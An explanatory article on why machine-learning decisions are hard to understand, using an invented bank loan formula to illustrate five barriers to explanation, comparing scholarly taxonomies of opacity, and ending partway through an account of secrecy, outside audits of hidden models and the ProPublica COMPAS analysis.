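# Five barriers to explaining machine-learning decisions: secrecy, technical illiteracy, complexity, semantic mapping and missing domain knowledge

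## What it takes to understand a model's decision

Banks, courts, employers and schools use machine-learning models in decisions about people, such as who gets a loan, a job interview or a school place. A machine-learning model is a mathematical function that turns inputs into a prediction or a decision. Developers set the function's exact form by fitting it to data on past cases, not by writing rules. People who use a model or are affected by its decisions often cannot tell why it gave a particular answer. This is usually called opacity, and an opaque system is called a black box.

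Sokol and Flach (2021), in *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder*, trace interest in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) to the expert systems of the 1970s. Christoph Molnar, in the *Introduction* to his textbook on interpretable machine learning, dates the start of the recent boom to around 2015. Much of the work since then has gone into techniques for producing explanations. But a reader may not understand even an accurate explanation, because opacity has several causes: secrecy, technical illiteracy, complexity, a mismatch between the model's quantities and human concepts, and missing knowledge of the decision's subject area. A loan model with three inputs can illustrate all five.

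### A loan model small enough to read

Take an invented bank that scores every applicant with this formula:

Score = 2.0 − 3.0 × debt ratio − 0.5 × missed payments + 0.4 × f17

The bank approves the loan if the score is 0 or higher. The formula is the model. Its input quantities, called features, are debt ratio (here, the share of income that goes to repaying debts), missed payments and f17. The number in front of each feature is its weight, which is how much the score changes when that feature goes up by one. The 2.0 is every applicant's starting score. The name f17 is a column label in the bank's database, and nobody at the bank remembers what it stands for.

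One applicant has a debt ratio of 0.5, two missed payments and an f17 of 0.5.

| | Applicant's value | Weight | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting score | | | +2.0 |
| Debt ratio | 0.5 | −3.0 | −1.5 |
| Missed payments | 2 | −0.5 | −1.0 |
| f17 | 0.5 | +0.4 | +0.2 |
| Score | | | −0.3 |

The bank refuses her. With one missed payment instead of two she would have scored 0.2, and the bank would have approved the loan.

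The half-point deduction for a missed payment came from training, the process of fitting the weights to data, and not from a decision by anyone at the bank. In one common procedure, software uses provisional weights to score past borrowers whose outcomes the bank already knows. It measures how far the scores are from those outcomes, shifts each weight a little in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats the process. The size of the shifts depends on a setting called the learning rate, which Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* describes as a multiplier on each increase or decrease.

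Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, explains that developers choose the kind of model, the learning algorithm and the training data, but do not typically choose the final values of the weights, so they do not wholly determine how the model solves the problem. Although they can usually look up the weights, they are often the first to ask for an explanation of their own system.

### Interpretable models and post-hoc explanations

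An interpretable model is one that developers build so that people can follow its own calculation. The loan formula qualifies, and so would a short list of if-then rules. Molnar's example, in his *Methods Overview*, is the choice of logistic regression, which adds up weighted features much as the bank's formula does, over a random forest, which pools the answers of many decision trees. (A decision tree is a flowchart of questions that ends in a prediction.)

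A post-hoc explanation is an account of a model's behaviour that a separate method produces after training. Developers mostly use these methods when a model is too hard to follow, but they can also use them on interpretable models, as Molnar points out in *Taxonomy of Interpretability Methods*.

A feature attribution gives each feature a number for its share in a prediction. The last column of the table is a simple attribution, in which the debt ratio lowered the applicant's score the most, at −1.5. But a share is always relative to some starting point, and the table compares the applicant with an imaginary person who has zero for every feature. Suppose the bank's typical applicant has a debt ratio of 0.3, no missed payments and an f17 of 0.5, and so scores 1.3. Compared with that person, the refused applicant loses 0.6 points for her debts and 1.0 for her missed payments, so the missed payments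 lowered her score the most. Both attributions are arithmetically correct, but a reader who doesn't know which comparison was used can easily draw the wrong conclusion from either.

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the decision, such as "One missed payment fewer and you would have got the loan". Other examples are "with a debt ratio of 0.4" and "with an f17 of 1.25". Either change would bring the score to exactly 0, but the second explanation is of no use to anyone. Most refusals have several counterfactuals, so somebody has to choose which to give. Sokol and Flach describe an applicant who is told that the bank would have approved her had she been ten years younger, which may be true but gives her nothing to act on.

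For the loan formula, anyone can check either kind of explanation by hand. For a model that nobody can work through by hand, the explanation often rests on an approximation, so its faithfulness, the degree to which it matches what the model computes, must be assessed separately. Sokol and Flach regard weak faithfulness as a trade-off of using methods that developers can apply to any model.

### Understanding as correct inference

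Even if the applicant has the formula, the table and a counterfactual, there is no agreed definition of understanding by which to judge whether she understands the decision. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0* (2023), a manifesto on the field's open problems, describes an ongoing disagreement among philosophers. The traditional view holds that only true explanations can give understanding, while other views allow some of the information to be false. Sokol and Flach side with the more permissive view, using the example of an underground railway map, which gets distances and scale wrong but still gives passengers what they need to find their way.

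One way around the dispute is to define understanding by what a person can do. *In Terms of Explainability* (2026) defines it this way: people understand something if and only if they have one or more abilities related to understanding it. In *Forms of Understanding for XAI-Explanations*, Buschmeier and colleagues (2023) divide the result of an explanation into comprehension, which is knowing that something is so, and enabledness, which is knowing how to do or decide something. For decisions like the bank's, a workable definition is that a person understands the model to the extent that she can draw correct inferences about it, meaning conclusions that go beyond what she has just read. The advantage is that anyone can test for this, for example by asking the applicant what a third missed payment would have done and checking whether she arrives at −0.8.

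Different inferences need different knowledge, so a person may be able to make one but not another. The most familiar inference is why the model gave this outcome. The applicant's debts and missed payments took 2.5 points off her score, and the starting score and f17 added only 2.2.

A second inference, about what would change the outcome, is easy to misread as a claim about the world. Zhou and Danks (2020), in *Different “Intelligibility” for Different Folks*, give the example of a medical system whose diagnosis depends on a symptom. Changing the symptom in the input changes the diagnosis, but treating the symptom does not cure the disease. Similarly, an applicant who raises her f17 to 1.25 gets the loan but has not necessarily become more likely to repay it. Sokol and Flach therefore advise readers to treat a counterfactual as a description of the model's boundary between yes and no, unless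 it is based on a causal model.

It is harder to infer when the model will err. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, reviewed 32 papers that tested explanations on people, and they knew of no quantitative measure of human understanding that fell outside three targets. For a case *X*, these are the correct answer *f*(*X*), here whether the applicant would in fact repay; the model's answer *g*(*X*); and the error *z*(*X*), which is 1 where the two answers differ and 0 where they agree. The bank's formula is a complete statement of *g* but contains nothing about *f*, so studying it cannot reveal which refused applicants would have repaid. That takes knowledge about borrowers from another source. Chen and colleagues argue formally that explanations derived from a model can improve people's understanding of *g*, but not of *f* or *z*, unless one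 assumes something about the intuitions that people bring to the task.

Good test results do not show how a model makes its decisions. Molnar describes an image classifier that told wolves from dogs by the snow in the background, a flaw that did not lower its accuracy on the test pictures. Someone who knew only its accuracy would have had no reason to suspect that it might misclassify a wolf on grass.

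Understanding a decision can also require knowing whether the rule behind it is justified. The applicant may know exactly how the bank arrived at −0.3 and still object that missed payments from years ago should not count. Her objection is about lending and perhaps law, so checking the arithmetic cannot settle it. Chen and colleagues describe an auditor's main task as finding out whether the model's decisions and errors conform to laws and regulations. A bank can also defend a refusal with good reasons that played no part in the calculation. Sokol and Flach warn that such a justification does not necessarily contain the logic behind the decision.

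Designers expect users to ask similar questions. Liao and colleagues compiled a bank of these questions for *Questioning the AI* (2020), and *Identifying Explanation Needs of End-users* (2023) lists the bank's nine main categories: input, output, performance, how, why, why not, what if, how to be that, and how to still be this. Counterfactuals are relevant to several of these categories, but none is devoted to whether the rule is justified.

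### Opaque to whom

If understanding consists in drawing inferences, then what a person can infer depends on what she already knows as well as on what she sees. Sokol and Flach build their definition of explainability on this, and compress it into an equation:

Explainability = Reasoning (Transparency | Background Knowledge)

The vertical bar means "given", as in probability theory, though nobody can put numbers into this equation. Transparency stands for insights into the model that are open to inspection, such as the bank's formula. Background knowledge is what the person already knows about machine learning and the field of the decision. Reasoning means using that knowledge to draw a conclusion from the insights, and it produces understanding if it succeeds.

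The loan formula shows why the middle term matters. A newcomer who can see the whole formula finds a weight of 3.0 on the debt ratio and 0.5 on missed payments, and wrongly concludes that debt counts six times as much. Someone who knows a little statistics understands that weights are comparable only when the features have comparable scales, which these do not. Lowering the debt ratio from 0.5 to 0.4 changes the score by 0.3 points, less than the 0.5 points for a single missed payment.

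Repeating the calculation is not enough to understand the decision either. Anyone with a calculator can reproduce −0.3 from the formula without knowing what a debt ratio is. Sokol and Flach liken this to the Chinese Room, John Searle's thought experiment about a man who answers questions in Chinese by following a rule book but doesn't understand them.

According to Sokol and Flach, the person who receives the explanation need not do all the reasoning. People can read a small decision tree directly. A large one is just as open to inspection, but many readers can no longer process it, so Sokol and Flach propose giving that part of the work to an algorithm, which could search the tree for a similar case with the opposite outcome and report the difference. The definition is weakest on background knowledge, which has to fit the form in which the insight is presented. Sokol and Flach concede that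 what a given person knows is vague and hard to extract. The definition is therefore more useful for working out why an explanation failed than for predicting whether the next one will work.

A model's opacity therefore depends on who is trying to understand it and when. Zednik reaches the same view by drawing on the philosopher Paul Humphreys, who holds that a system is opaque to a particular agent at a particular time when that agent does not know everything about the system that is relevant to explaining it. Zednik's example is a system for assessing loan risk. The bank teller who types in the data needs to know what each field means and which output to pass on. The engineers who maintain the system need to know the intermediate quantities between input and output. Back-office staff, applicants and regulators have other purposes.

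Zhou and Danks sort the people who need to understand a model by their goals. Those affected by a decision need to know what would have changed it, those who use the system need to know what it is for and where it stops working, and engineers need to know its inner workings. People affected by a decision don't need to know what the engineers know. For example, someone who knows that a system computes *x*² − *y*² can predict its output for a different input without knowing whether it squares and subtracts or multiplies (*x* − *y*) by (*x* + *y*). So a bank that calls its model transparent says very little unless it also says to whom the model is transparent and for which inferences.

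### Five barriers and three kinds of remedy

A barrier here is a cause of opacity that could remain even if all the others were removed. *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018), like much other work, starts from Jenna Burrell's three forms of opacity, but there are five separate barriers in the loan example.

Secrecy means that someone who has information about the model deliberately withholds it, as when a bank rejects an applicant without disclosing its formula.

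Technical illiteracy is the lack of the programming, statistical or machine-learning knowledge needed to understand what the bank discloses. If the bank publishes its formula, an applicant without this knowledge cannot make sense of it, like the motorist in *Data over dialogue* (2025) who opens the bonnet without knowing how engines work. An expert's explanation may not help either. *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable* (2025) gives the example of an expert who explains a loan refusal with feature-importance scores that are accurate but meaningless to the applicant.

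Complexity means that a model has more parts or interactions than a person can follow, even with full access and technical skill. A real model might have 300 features that interact, so that the effect of a missed payment depends on the debt ratio, the length of employment and many other features. Three hundred features form 44,850 pairs and even more groups of three.

Semantic mapping means matching a model's features and internal quantities to human concepts, and the barrier is the lack of such a match. The feature f17 in the loan formula is an example. Every statistician can see that each unit of f17 adds 0.4 points, but none can say what the bank is rewarding.

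Domain knowledge is knowledge of the field that the decision concerns, rather than of machine learning. Only someone who knows lending would notice that the bank's "missed payments" include payments that borrower and lender had agreed to pause. If one of the applicant's two missed payments was such a pause, the correct count is one, her score should be 0.2, and she should have received the loan. The counterfactual she received was correct about the model, but she could not have discovered this mistake by reading it.

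The barriers interfere with different parts of Sokol and Flach's equation. Secrecy removes the transparent insight, technical illiteracy and missing domain knowledge are gaps in the background knowledge, and complexity prevents the reasoning. Semantic mapping is a barrier when a model uses a feature like f17, which its audience can't connect to anything they could already know.

People can lower these barriers in three ways. They can explain the model as it stands by giving the audience more or better information about it, such as its formula, an attribution or a counterfactual. They can change the model, for instance by dropping f17 or cutting 300 features to a dozen. Or they can improve the audience's reasoning, for instance by teaching a loan officer to compare weights or by making it a habit to ask what the bank counts as a missed payment.

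## How scholars have classified the barriers

Philosophers, computer scientists and legal scholars have drawn up several lists of the causes of opacity. They relied mostly on conceptual analysis, which uses cases to work out what a term covers and how it differs from related ones. A single case can be enough to establish a distinction. If a loan applicant has the bank's entire formula but can't read it, secrecy and technical illiteracy are different problems. But invented cases can't show how often banks withhold their formulas, or whether secrecy harms applicants more than not knowing statistics does. Those questions require court records, experiments and field studies.

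Distinguishing between the barriers is useful because the remedy depends on the cause, which is why Mann, Crook and colleagues (2023) drew up their own list in *Sources of Opacity in Computer Systems*. A court can order a bank to publish its formula, for example, but that will not help people who lack the technical training to read it.

### Burrell's three forms of opacity

Later authors often start from Jenna Burrell's *How the Machine “Thinks”* (2016), which distinguishes three forms of opacity. Companies and states may keep a system secret. People may be unable to read the code even when they can see it. And the way machine learning works may not match the way people think, which Burrell illustrates with a spam filter and a network that recognises handwritten digits. In a passage that *Data over dialogue* quotes, she contrasts mathematical optimisation in many dimensions with "the demands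 of human-scale reasoning and styles of semantic interpretation".

The optimisation is the training process, and each weight is one dimension. Training adjusts thousands or millions of weights to reduce the model's errors, whether or not a person could follow the resulting calculation or say what its quantities mean. A calculation can be hard to follow even if its quantities are easy to interpret, and vice versa.

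Suppose the bank replaces its formula with a decision tree twenty questions deep. A loan officer might ask any of the questions herself, such as whether the debt ratio is above 0.4. But a tree of that depth can have 1,048,576 endpoints. Anyone can trace one applicant through it, but nobody can keep the whole tree in mind and say how missed payments generally affect the outcome. Goodman and Flaxman call Burrell's three forms of opacity "barriers to transparency" in *European Union regulations on algorithmic decision-making and a “right to explanation”* (2016). They expect an adequate explanation to answer at least questions such as whether the model is less likely to recommend a loan if the applicant belongs to a minority. A person who had only the printed tree could understand every line and still be unable to answer that question.

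For the opposite case, suppose the bank keeps its short formula and finds out how its database calculates the mysterious f17:

f17 = 0.01 × months at current address − 0.1 × weekly card payments before noon + 0.2 × number of direct debits

The refused applicant has lived at her address for 30 months, makes four card payments before noon each week and has three direct debits, which gives 0.3 − 0.4 + 0.6 = 0.5. The sum is easy and each input is familiar, but the total doesn't correspond to anything people have a word for.

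Neural networks, which pass their inputs through many layers of weighted sums, usually have both problems. That may be why Burrell treated them as one. The philosophers Facchini and Termine, in *Towards a Taxonomy for the Opacity of AI Systems*, write that the values inside such a network have a purely instrumental meaning, in that they are the values that minimise the error. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) calls this "representational opacity", Paul Humphreys's term, and quotes Alvarado and Humphreys, who asked in an earlier paper whether people could ever know what some of these representations are.

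*Data over dialogue* treats Burrell's mismatch as a single barrier, which it calls "cognitive mismatch", and attributes it to neural networks, tree ensembles and several other kinds of model. The single term hides a difference between these models. A tree ensemble such as a random forest, if its trees split on ordinary features, is hard to understand because it has so many trees. A network that constructs its own features can be hard to understand even when the reader has only one feature to interpret. *Four Facets of AI Transparency* (Larsson et al., 2022) covers Burrell's mismatch with two of its four facets.

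Burrell's list also leaves out people who can read the model but don't know the field. Larsson et al. point out that by technical illiteracy she mainly means an inability to code. The five barriers come from splitting one of her three forms, the mismatch, into complexity and semantic mapping, and adding missing domain knowledge.

### Knowledge of machine learning and knowledge of the field

Burrell's category of technical illiteracy is hard to widen to cover every kind of ignorance, because the people who know most about machine learning are often not the people who know most about lending or medicine. In *Beyond Expertise and Roles* (2021), Harini Suresh and colleagues reject the usual practice of sorting people into experts and laypeople, or by job title, and instead describe what a person knows along two dimensions. Knowledge can be formal (theory), instrumental (knowing how to use something)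 or personal (lived experience), and it can concern machine learning, the domain that the data come from, or the wider social setting, which they call the milieu.

At the bank, formal knowledge of machine learning would include the theory behind logistic regression, while instrumental knowledge would be the ability to fit a logistic regression model with software. A loan officer has instrumental knowledge of lending because she processes applications every day. The applicant may have no training in either subject, but she knows from experience why people fall behind on payments, and she may know how the bank has treated her neighbours. So a layperson can have some domain knowledge that an engineer lacks.

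Technical and domain knowledge also protect people against different mistakes. *(Un)reasonable Allure of Ante-hoc Interpretability for High-stakes Domains* (2023) points out that even a transparent model implicitly relies on its readers having both. It mentions the common belief that the feature at the top of a decision tree must be the most important one. Even long experience in lending would not correct this belief, because it is a misunderstanding about decision trees.

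The same fact about a model can require either technical or domain knowledge, depending on how the developer words it. In an experiment reported in *Policy alone is probably not the solution* (2025), developers who had to explain a medical model wrote about its "confusion matrix", a table of right and wrong answers. Medical readers would have expected sensitivity, the share of sick patients that a test detects. Anyone who knows both terms can calculate the sensitivity from the table.

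### How other lists compare

*On Epistemic Opacity in Computing and the Division of Labor*, a post in a philosophy newsletter, raises a different objection to Burrell, that she divides opacity into three kinds without defining it. Without a definition, it is hard to tell whether a list is complete. Mann and colleagues do define opacity, calling a system opaque if some barrier stands in the way of knowing or understanding it. Their definition covers almost any obstacle, and they identify eight sources of opacity.

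They attribute two of the eight, complexity and foreign representation, to the structure of the system. Foreign representation covers two situations. In the first, a network has learned a pattern that matches a human concept, such as a tree, but has spread it over many numbers, so only the format is unfamiliar. In the second, the network responds to subtle patterns that mean nothing to people. Only the second is a semantic mapping barrier in the strict sense, because in the first a match exists, though someone still has to find it.

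Three more sources arise when the person trying to understand the system lacks skills and background knowledge, tools, or resources such as time, money and computing power. The last three arise from the way people organise their work, and are intentional concealment, lost knowledge, and epistemic dependence (having to rely on colleagues whose work one cannot judge). Mann and colleagues also sketch a procedure for identifying which source applies in a given case.

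In *What does it mean to ask for an “explainable” algorithm?*, a post on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, the computer scientist Ed Felten distinguishes four complaints people may have when they say that nobody has explained an algorithm to them. Confidentiality means that somebody knows how the algorithm reached the decision but won't tell. Complexity means that all the information is available but is too much for a person to understand. Unreasonableness means that the rule is clear and has good statistical support but makes no sense to people. Felten imagines a lender that uses the colour of applicants' socks because studies have shown that it predicts default. Injustice means that people understand the rule and think it is wrong.

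Felten argues that complexity can prevent only big-picture understanding, because one can always rerun the algorithm with a different age or income and see what would have changed. One commenter replied that a model may respond erratically to small changes, so that knowing the results for an extra $500, $1,000 and $1,500 of income would not help predict the result for an extra $501. If understanding means drawing correct inferences, the commenter has the better argument. An applicant facing an erratic model can see the result of each run but cannot infer the next one, and she can run the model only if someone gives her access.

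The sock rule is hard to classify under the five barriers. Andrew Selbst and Solon Barocas, in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (2018), call such rules nonintuitive and distinguish them from rules that people cannot understand. If an economist knows why sock colour predicts default, the applicant lacks domain knowledge that the economist could supply. If nobody knows, no one can teach her the reason, and the difficulty, as Felten says, is in explaining the world rather than the algorithm.

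Facchini and Termine use the term link opacity for a problem close to missing domain knowledge. A model has link opacity when it provides too little information about the causes, mechanisms or laws behind what it predicts. They imagine a molecular biologist who wants to know how certain mutations lead to a disease. Even if she could read every line of a decision tree, she would find it as opaque as a neural network, because neither explains the mechanism. This is a serious problem for a scientist using the model to study disease, but it is not a failure to understand the model.

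Facchini and Termine's other two categories concern the model. Access opacity arises when people cannot find out which elements of a system matter or what role they play, and they trace it to three factors that correspond to Burrell's three forms. Semantic opacity arises when the format a model uses prevents people from interpreting what it has learned or the steps of its inference.

| | Secrecy | Technical illiteracy | Complexity | Semantic mapping | Domain knowledge | Outside the five |
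|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burrell | Secrecy | Technical illiteracy | Part of the mismatch | Part of the mismatch | None | None |
| Felten | Confidentiality | None | Complexity | None | Partly, as unreasonableness | Injustice |
| Facchini and Termine | Access opacity | Access opacity | Access opacity | Semantic opacity | Partly, in access opacity | Link opacity |
| Mann and colleagues | Intentional concealment | Missing skills and background knowledge | Complexity | Foreign representation | Missing skills and background knowledge | Missing tools, lacking resources, epistemic dependence, lost knowledge |

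Secrecy and complexity appear in all four lists in some form. No list has a separate entry for domain knowledge, although Mann and colleagues mention it alongside computer science as a kind of expertise people may lack. The agreement is weak evidence that secrecy and complexity matter most, because at least three of the four lists are not independent. Mann and colleagues built on Burrell, as did Facchini and Termine.

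### Whether each barrier can occur alone

If the five barriers are distinct, it should be possible to describe a case for each in which it alone prevents understanding. The twenty-question tree is such a case for complexity, provided the bank publishes it and the reader knows statistics and lending. The recipe for f17 is one for semantic mapping. The other three cases need only a simpler model, a logistic regression that estimates the chance of repayment from debt ratio and missed payments.

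Secrecy is the easiest barrier to isolate. For example, a bank might refuse to show its model to an auditor who has worked as both a statistician and a lender. If she could see it, she would understand it within minutes, so secrecy is the only barrier.

Now suppose the bank publishes the model and an experienced loan officer reads it. She finds a weight of −0.5 on missed payments and takes it to mean that each missed payment halves an applicant's chance of repaying. In a logistic regression, however, each missed payment subtracts 0.5 from the logarithm of the odds, which are the chance of repayment divided by the chance of default. This multiplies the odds by about 0.61, so one more missed payment lowers an applicant's estimated chance of repaying from 80 per cent to about 71 per cent. Technical illiteracy is the loan officer's only barrier, because she has the whole model, it is small, and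 she knows what a missed payment is.

A statistician who has just joined the bank reads the same page and correctly works out the fall from 80 to 71. But suppose many of the bank's customers are farmers who earn most of their money at harvest, fall behind every summer and catch up every autumn. The loan officer would expect the model to underrate them, but the statistician would have no reason to, because she lacks domain knowledge. The published model is therefore opaque to each of them for a different reason, and in a short conversation each could explain what the other is missing.

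These cases show that the barriers can occur separately, but they don't show that this is usual. *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable* draws on research that identified four barriers to transferring knowledge between people in organisations. These include the parties interpreting shared information differently and the recipient lacking the related knowledge needed to absorb it. According to the paper, these barriers can operate alone or together.

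Distinct barriers can also cause one another. Facchini and Termine claim that their three main forms of opacity are logically independent, meaning that none is necessary or sufficient for another. But they also say that semantic opacity causes link opacity whenever scientists cannot interpret the parts of the model relevant to what they are studying. The two statements are compatible only if independence means that the forms sometimes occur apart. A bank's secrecy can also prolong its customers' technical illiteracy, since people have little reason to learn to read models they are not allowed to see.

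### Limits of the model and limits of the audience

Mann and colleagues attribute complexity and semantic mapping to the structure of the system, but add that one can also see complexity as a product of human cognitive limits, and that a representation is foreign only in relation to humans. A being with a much better memory could take in a million endpoints at once, and a being with different concepts might find f17 natural.

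Sokol and Flach make a similar objection to a shorter list by the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who gives two main sources of opacity: a system may be proprietary, or it may be too complex for any human to comprehend. The phrase "any human" suggests a sharp line between complexity and ignorance, whereas Sokol and Flach prefer a continuous spectrum of understanding that depends on people's mental capacity and background knowledge. A practised analyst might understand a decision tree with thirty endpoints while a newcomer manages five, so no particular size separates trees that are hard for beginners from trees that are hard for everyone.

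The line between technical illiteracy and complexity is blurred, but the two barriers still have different remedies. Training might teach a newcomer to follow a decision tree with thirty endpoints, but no course will teach anyone to follow one with a million. Someone has to shrink a tree that large or have a program search it.

The boundary between semantic mapping and missing domain knowledge can move over time. Mann and colleagues suggest, as one remedy, introducing new concepts into the language. Suppose researchers discovered that f17 measures how irregular a person's income is, and lenders began to use the term "income irregularity". A loan officer puzzled by f17 would then be missing domain knowledge that a colleague could explain to her, whereas no colleague could have helped before the discovery. How a case is classified therefore depends on what people in the field know at the time.

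The objection is a stronger argument against the idea that opacity is simply a property of certain models. Facchini and Termine call this the received view among researchers in explainable AI, and suggest that it is popular because most of those researchers are computer scientists, who want to check how a system works internally. Scientists who study human vision, by contrast, regard neural networks as more transparent than rule-based models, because the networks show how something that works a little like a brain could carry out visual processes. Even secrecy depends on the audience, since the bank knows the formula that it keeps from the applicant.

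### Causes that the five leave out

A sixth barrier would be any cause of opacity that could remain once the five were gone. Completely lost knowledge qualifies. If a bank has deleted its training data and the staff who prepared the data have died, nobody, however skilled, can find out why the weight on missed payments is −0.5 and not −0.6, even though no one is withholding information.

Mann and colleagues give the less extreme example of COBOL, a 1950s programming language that still runs many business systems while the last generation of people who know it is retiring. Programmers can still learn COBOL, so this is closer to technical illiteracy on a large scale. The bank's f17 also began as a case of lost knowledge. If an old manual had shown that f17 meant years at the current address, there would have been a matching concept all along.

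Missing tools are harder to separate from complexity. An auditor who has a tree with a million endpoints and no software to search it faces both problems, and a good search program would reduce both. A lack of time is more clearly a separate problem. *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable* describes an expert and a layperson who are honest and willing, and who already share the knowledge needed for an explanation, but who run out of time before they find the right comparison.

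Dependence on other experts is familiar to every programmer who uses someone else's software library without looking inside. For each person involved, it is a gap in technical or domain knowledge, but it merits a separate entry because the group may understand a system that no member understands alone. Mann and colleagues think people may have to accept this dependence as a necessary evil, and they recommend deferring to experts, which requires trustworthy institutions.

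Injustice does not belong on a list of barriers to understanding. Kevin Werbach, commenting on Felten's post, asked whether it was an explanation problem, since one can often explain an unfair result well by pointing to biased training data. Felten replied that people who demand an explanation sometimes want a justification, and that a judge who has to explain a sentence will normally justify it. His reply accounts for how people talk, but it also supports leaving injustice out, because someone who demands a justification may understand the rule perfectly.

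Other scholars classify opacity by what a person fails to understand. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) separates prediction opacity, which concerns the finished model, from learning opacity, which concerns how training produced it. Facchini and Termine likewise divide access opacity according to whether it concerns the training data, the training procedure or the resulting model. One of the five barriers can affect some of these and not others. For instance, a company can keep its training data secret while publishing its model, and the data can be too extensive to check even if the model is short.

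Update opacity is a recent addition of this kind. Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, defines it as users' inability to understand how or why an update has changed a system's reasoning or behaviour. Developers update models because conditions change and the training data no longer reflects them. A hospital's neighbourhood may become richer, for example, and its patients' illnesses may change. Hatherley imagines a doctor who enters the same three inputs for two similar patients, one before an update and one after, and gets two different diagnoses, the newer of which is not necessarily right. He also cites Bansal and colleagues (2019), who found that updates disrupted users' sense of when to rely on a model and sharply reduced the accuracy of people and models working together until the users had adjusted.

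The loan formula suggests that update opacity adds something new to explain, but no new barrier to explaining it. Suppose the refused applicant returns when only one missed payment remains on her record, expecting a score of 0.2, but the bank has since retrained the model and changed the weight on missed payments from −0.5 to −0.8. She now scores −0.1, and the bank refuses her again. If the bank published both formulas, she could see how the update had changed the decision. If it withheld the old formula, the barrier would be secrecy, and if it had overwritten the old formula, the barrier would be lost knowledge. If the model were a network in which a million weights had shifted, the barrier would be complexity. To understand why the weight changed, which is a question about learning opacity, she would need to know about the new training data.

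Hatherley calls update opacity a sub-type of opacity, but it deserves separate attention because correct explanations of two decisions may not explain the difference between them. Missed payments took 1.0 points off in the applicant's first attribution and only 0.8 in her second. Unless she divides each figure by the number of missed payments, she will conclude that the bank has become more lenient.

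## What court cases and outside audits show about secrecy

Most of the evidence on secrecy comes from lawsuits and from outsiders who have tried to work out what a hidden model does. Both leave detailed records, because a company that wants to protect its formula has to tell a judge why, and auditors have to say which data they could not get. These records can show what goes wrong when a model is secret, but not how often, because people sue over models they know about and auditors study models they can get data on.

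### What a company can withhold, and why

Selbst and Barocas distinguish secrecy about a model's existence from secrecy about its operation. Consumers are unaware of many scoring systems, often because the companies that run them serve other businesses. An applicant who doesn't know that a bank scored her cannot ask for the score. If the bank admits to using a model, it can still withhold several kinds of information, and withholding each kind prevents a different inference.

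| Withheld | What the applicant cannot infer without it |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Whether the bank uses the model for the kind of decision it was built for |
| Features | Which facts about her counted, and whether any were wrong or unlawful to use |
| Weights | How much each fact mattered, and what would have reversed the refusal |
| Code | Whether the software really calculates the formula |
| Training data | Whether the past borrowers resembled her, and why a missed payment costs 0.5 points |
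| Test results | How often the model is wrong, and about whom |

In the court cases below, trade secrecy is the usual reason for withholding information. As Selbst and Barocas point out, a firm can claim this protection only if it deliberately restricts access to its method, which gives it an incentive to disclose as little as possible. Firms also worry that people will manipulate their inputs once they know what counts. Security and privacy can also be reasons, since thieves could use a published fraud model to learn which transactions get through, and training data consists of other people's records. A company may simply want to avoid scrutiny, but it is unlikely to admit this in court, and outsiders can rarely prove it.

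Each reason for secrecy justifies withholding only some information about a bank's lending model. Privacy justifies withholding past borrowers' records, but not the weight the model gives to missed payments. The risk of gaming is a reason to hide features and weights, but applicants can't game the bank's error rate. A competitor could copy the formula, but would gain much less from knowing how often it fails. Test results are therefore the hardest to justify keeping secret.

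### Working out a model from its answers

A bank may not be able to keep its model's weights secret if outsiders can query the model. Suppose it hides the loan formula but returns a score for any application, and an auditor knows that the formula adds three weighted features to a starting score. She needs four equations to find the three weights and the starting score.

| Debt ratio | Missed payments | f17 | Score returned | What the auditor learns |
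|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.0 | Starting score is 2.0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | −1.0 | Weight on debt ratio is −3.0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.5 | Weight on missed payments is −0.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 2.4 | Weight on f17 is +0.4 |

Any four queries work as long as none of the equations follows from the other three. If all four applicants had an f17 of 0.5, the auditor could not separate the starting score from the contribution of f17, however much the applicants' debts differed. The auditor would learn only that the two add up to 2.2. Tramèr and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, used the same kind of algebra to copy models behind commercial prediction services.

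If the bank returns only yes or no, each query gives an inequality instead of an equation. From the refusal of the applicant with a debt ratio of 0.5, two missed payments and an f17 of 0.5, the auditor learns only this:

Starting score + 0.5 × debt weight + 2 × missed-payment weight + 0.5 × f17 weight < 0

Countless sets of weights satisfy that condition, but the auditor can still search for the boundary between approval and refusal. She keeps the other two features fixed and finds that the bank approves a debt ratio of 0.3 and refuses 0.5. She then tries 0.4, which the bank approves, and 0.45, which it refuses. Each query halves the remaining gap, so ten queries narrow it from 0.2 to about 0.0002. By repeating this with different values for the other features, she can work out the ratios between the weights, for instance that one missed payment counts against an applicant as much as a rise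 of about 0.17 in the debt ratio. She can never find the weights themselves, because a bank that doubled every number in its formula would make the same decisions.

Both methods rely on knowing the form of the model. A model with 300 features that also has a weight for each pair of features has 45,151 unknown numbers, including the starting score, and so requires at least that many queries. The equations for a neural network are not simple sums, and different sets of weights can give the same answers. An auditor might build a copy that agrees with the original on every input she has tried but differs on others.

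Unknown inputs are a worse problem, because extra queries may not reveal them. Suppose the bank also deducts points for a short employment history, which it looks up itself. An auditor who has only customers' scores and ages will find that young people score lower, and may wrongly report that the formula penalizes youth.

### The dispute over COMPAS

Unknown inputs complicated the best-known audit of a secret model. COMPAS is a set of scores that US courts and prisons use to estimate, among other things, whether a defendant will reoffend. Its developer, Northpointe (now equivant), does not publish the calculation. Shortly before the news organisation ProPublica published its investigation of COMPAS in 2016, Northpointe told ProPublica the basics of the formula, including that education and employment count, but withheld the specific calculations as proprietary.

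ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* reports that the journalists chose Broward County, Florida, partly because the state has strong open-records laws. They obtained the scores of all 18,610 people the county assessed in 2013 and 2014, and kept the 11,757 who were assessed before trial. They matched the scores with criminal records by name and date of birth. In a random sample of 400 cases, 3.75 per cent of the matches were wrong.

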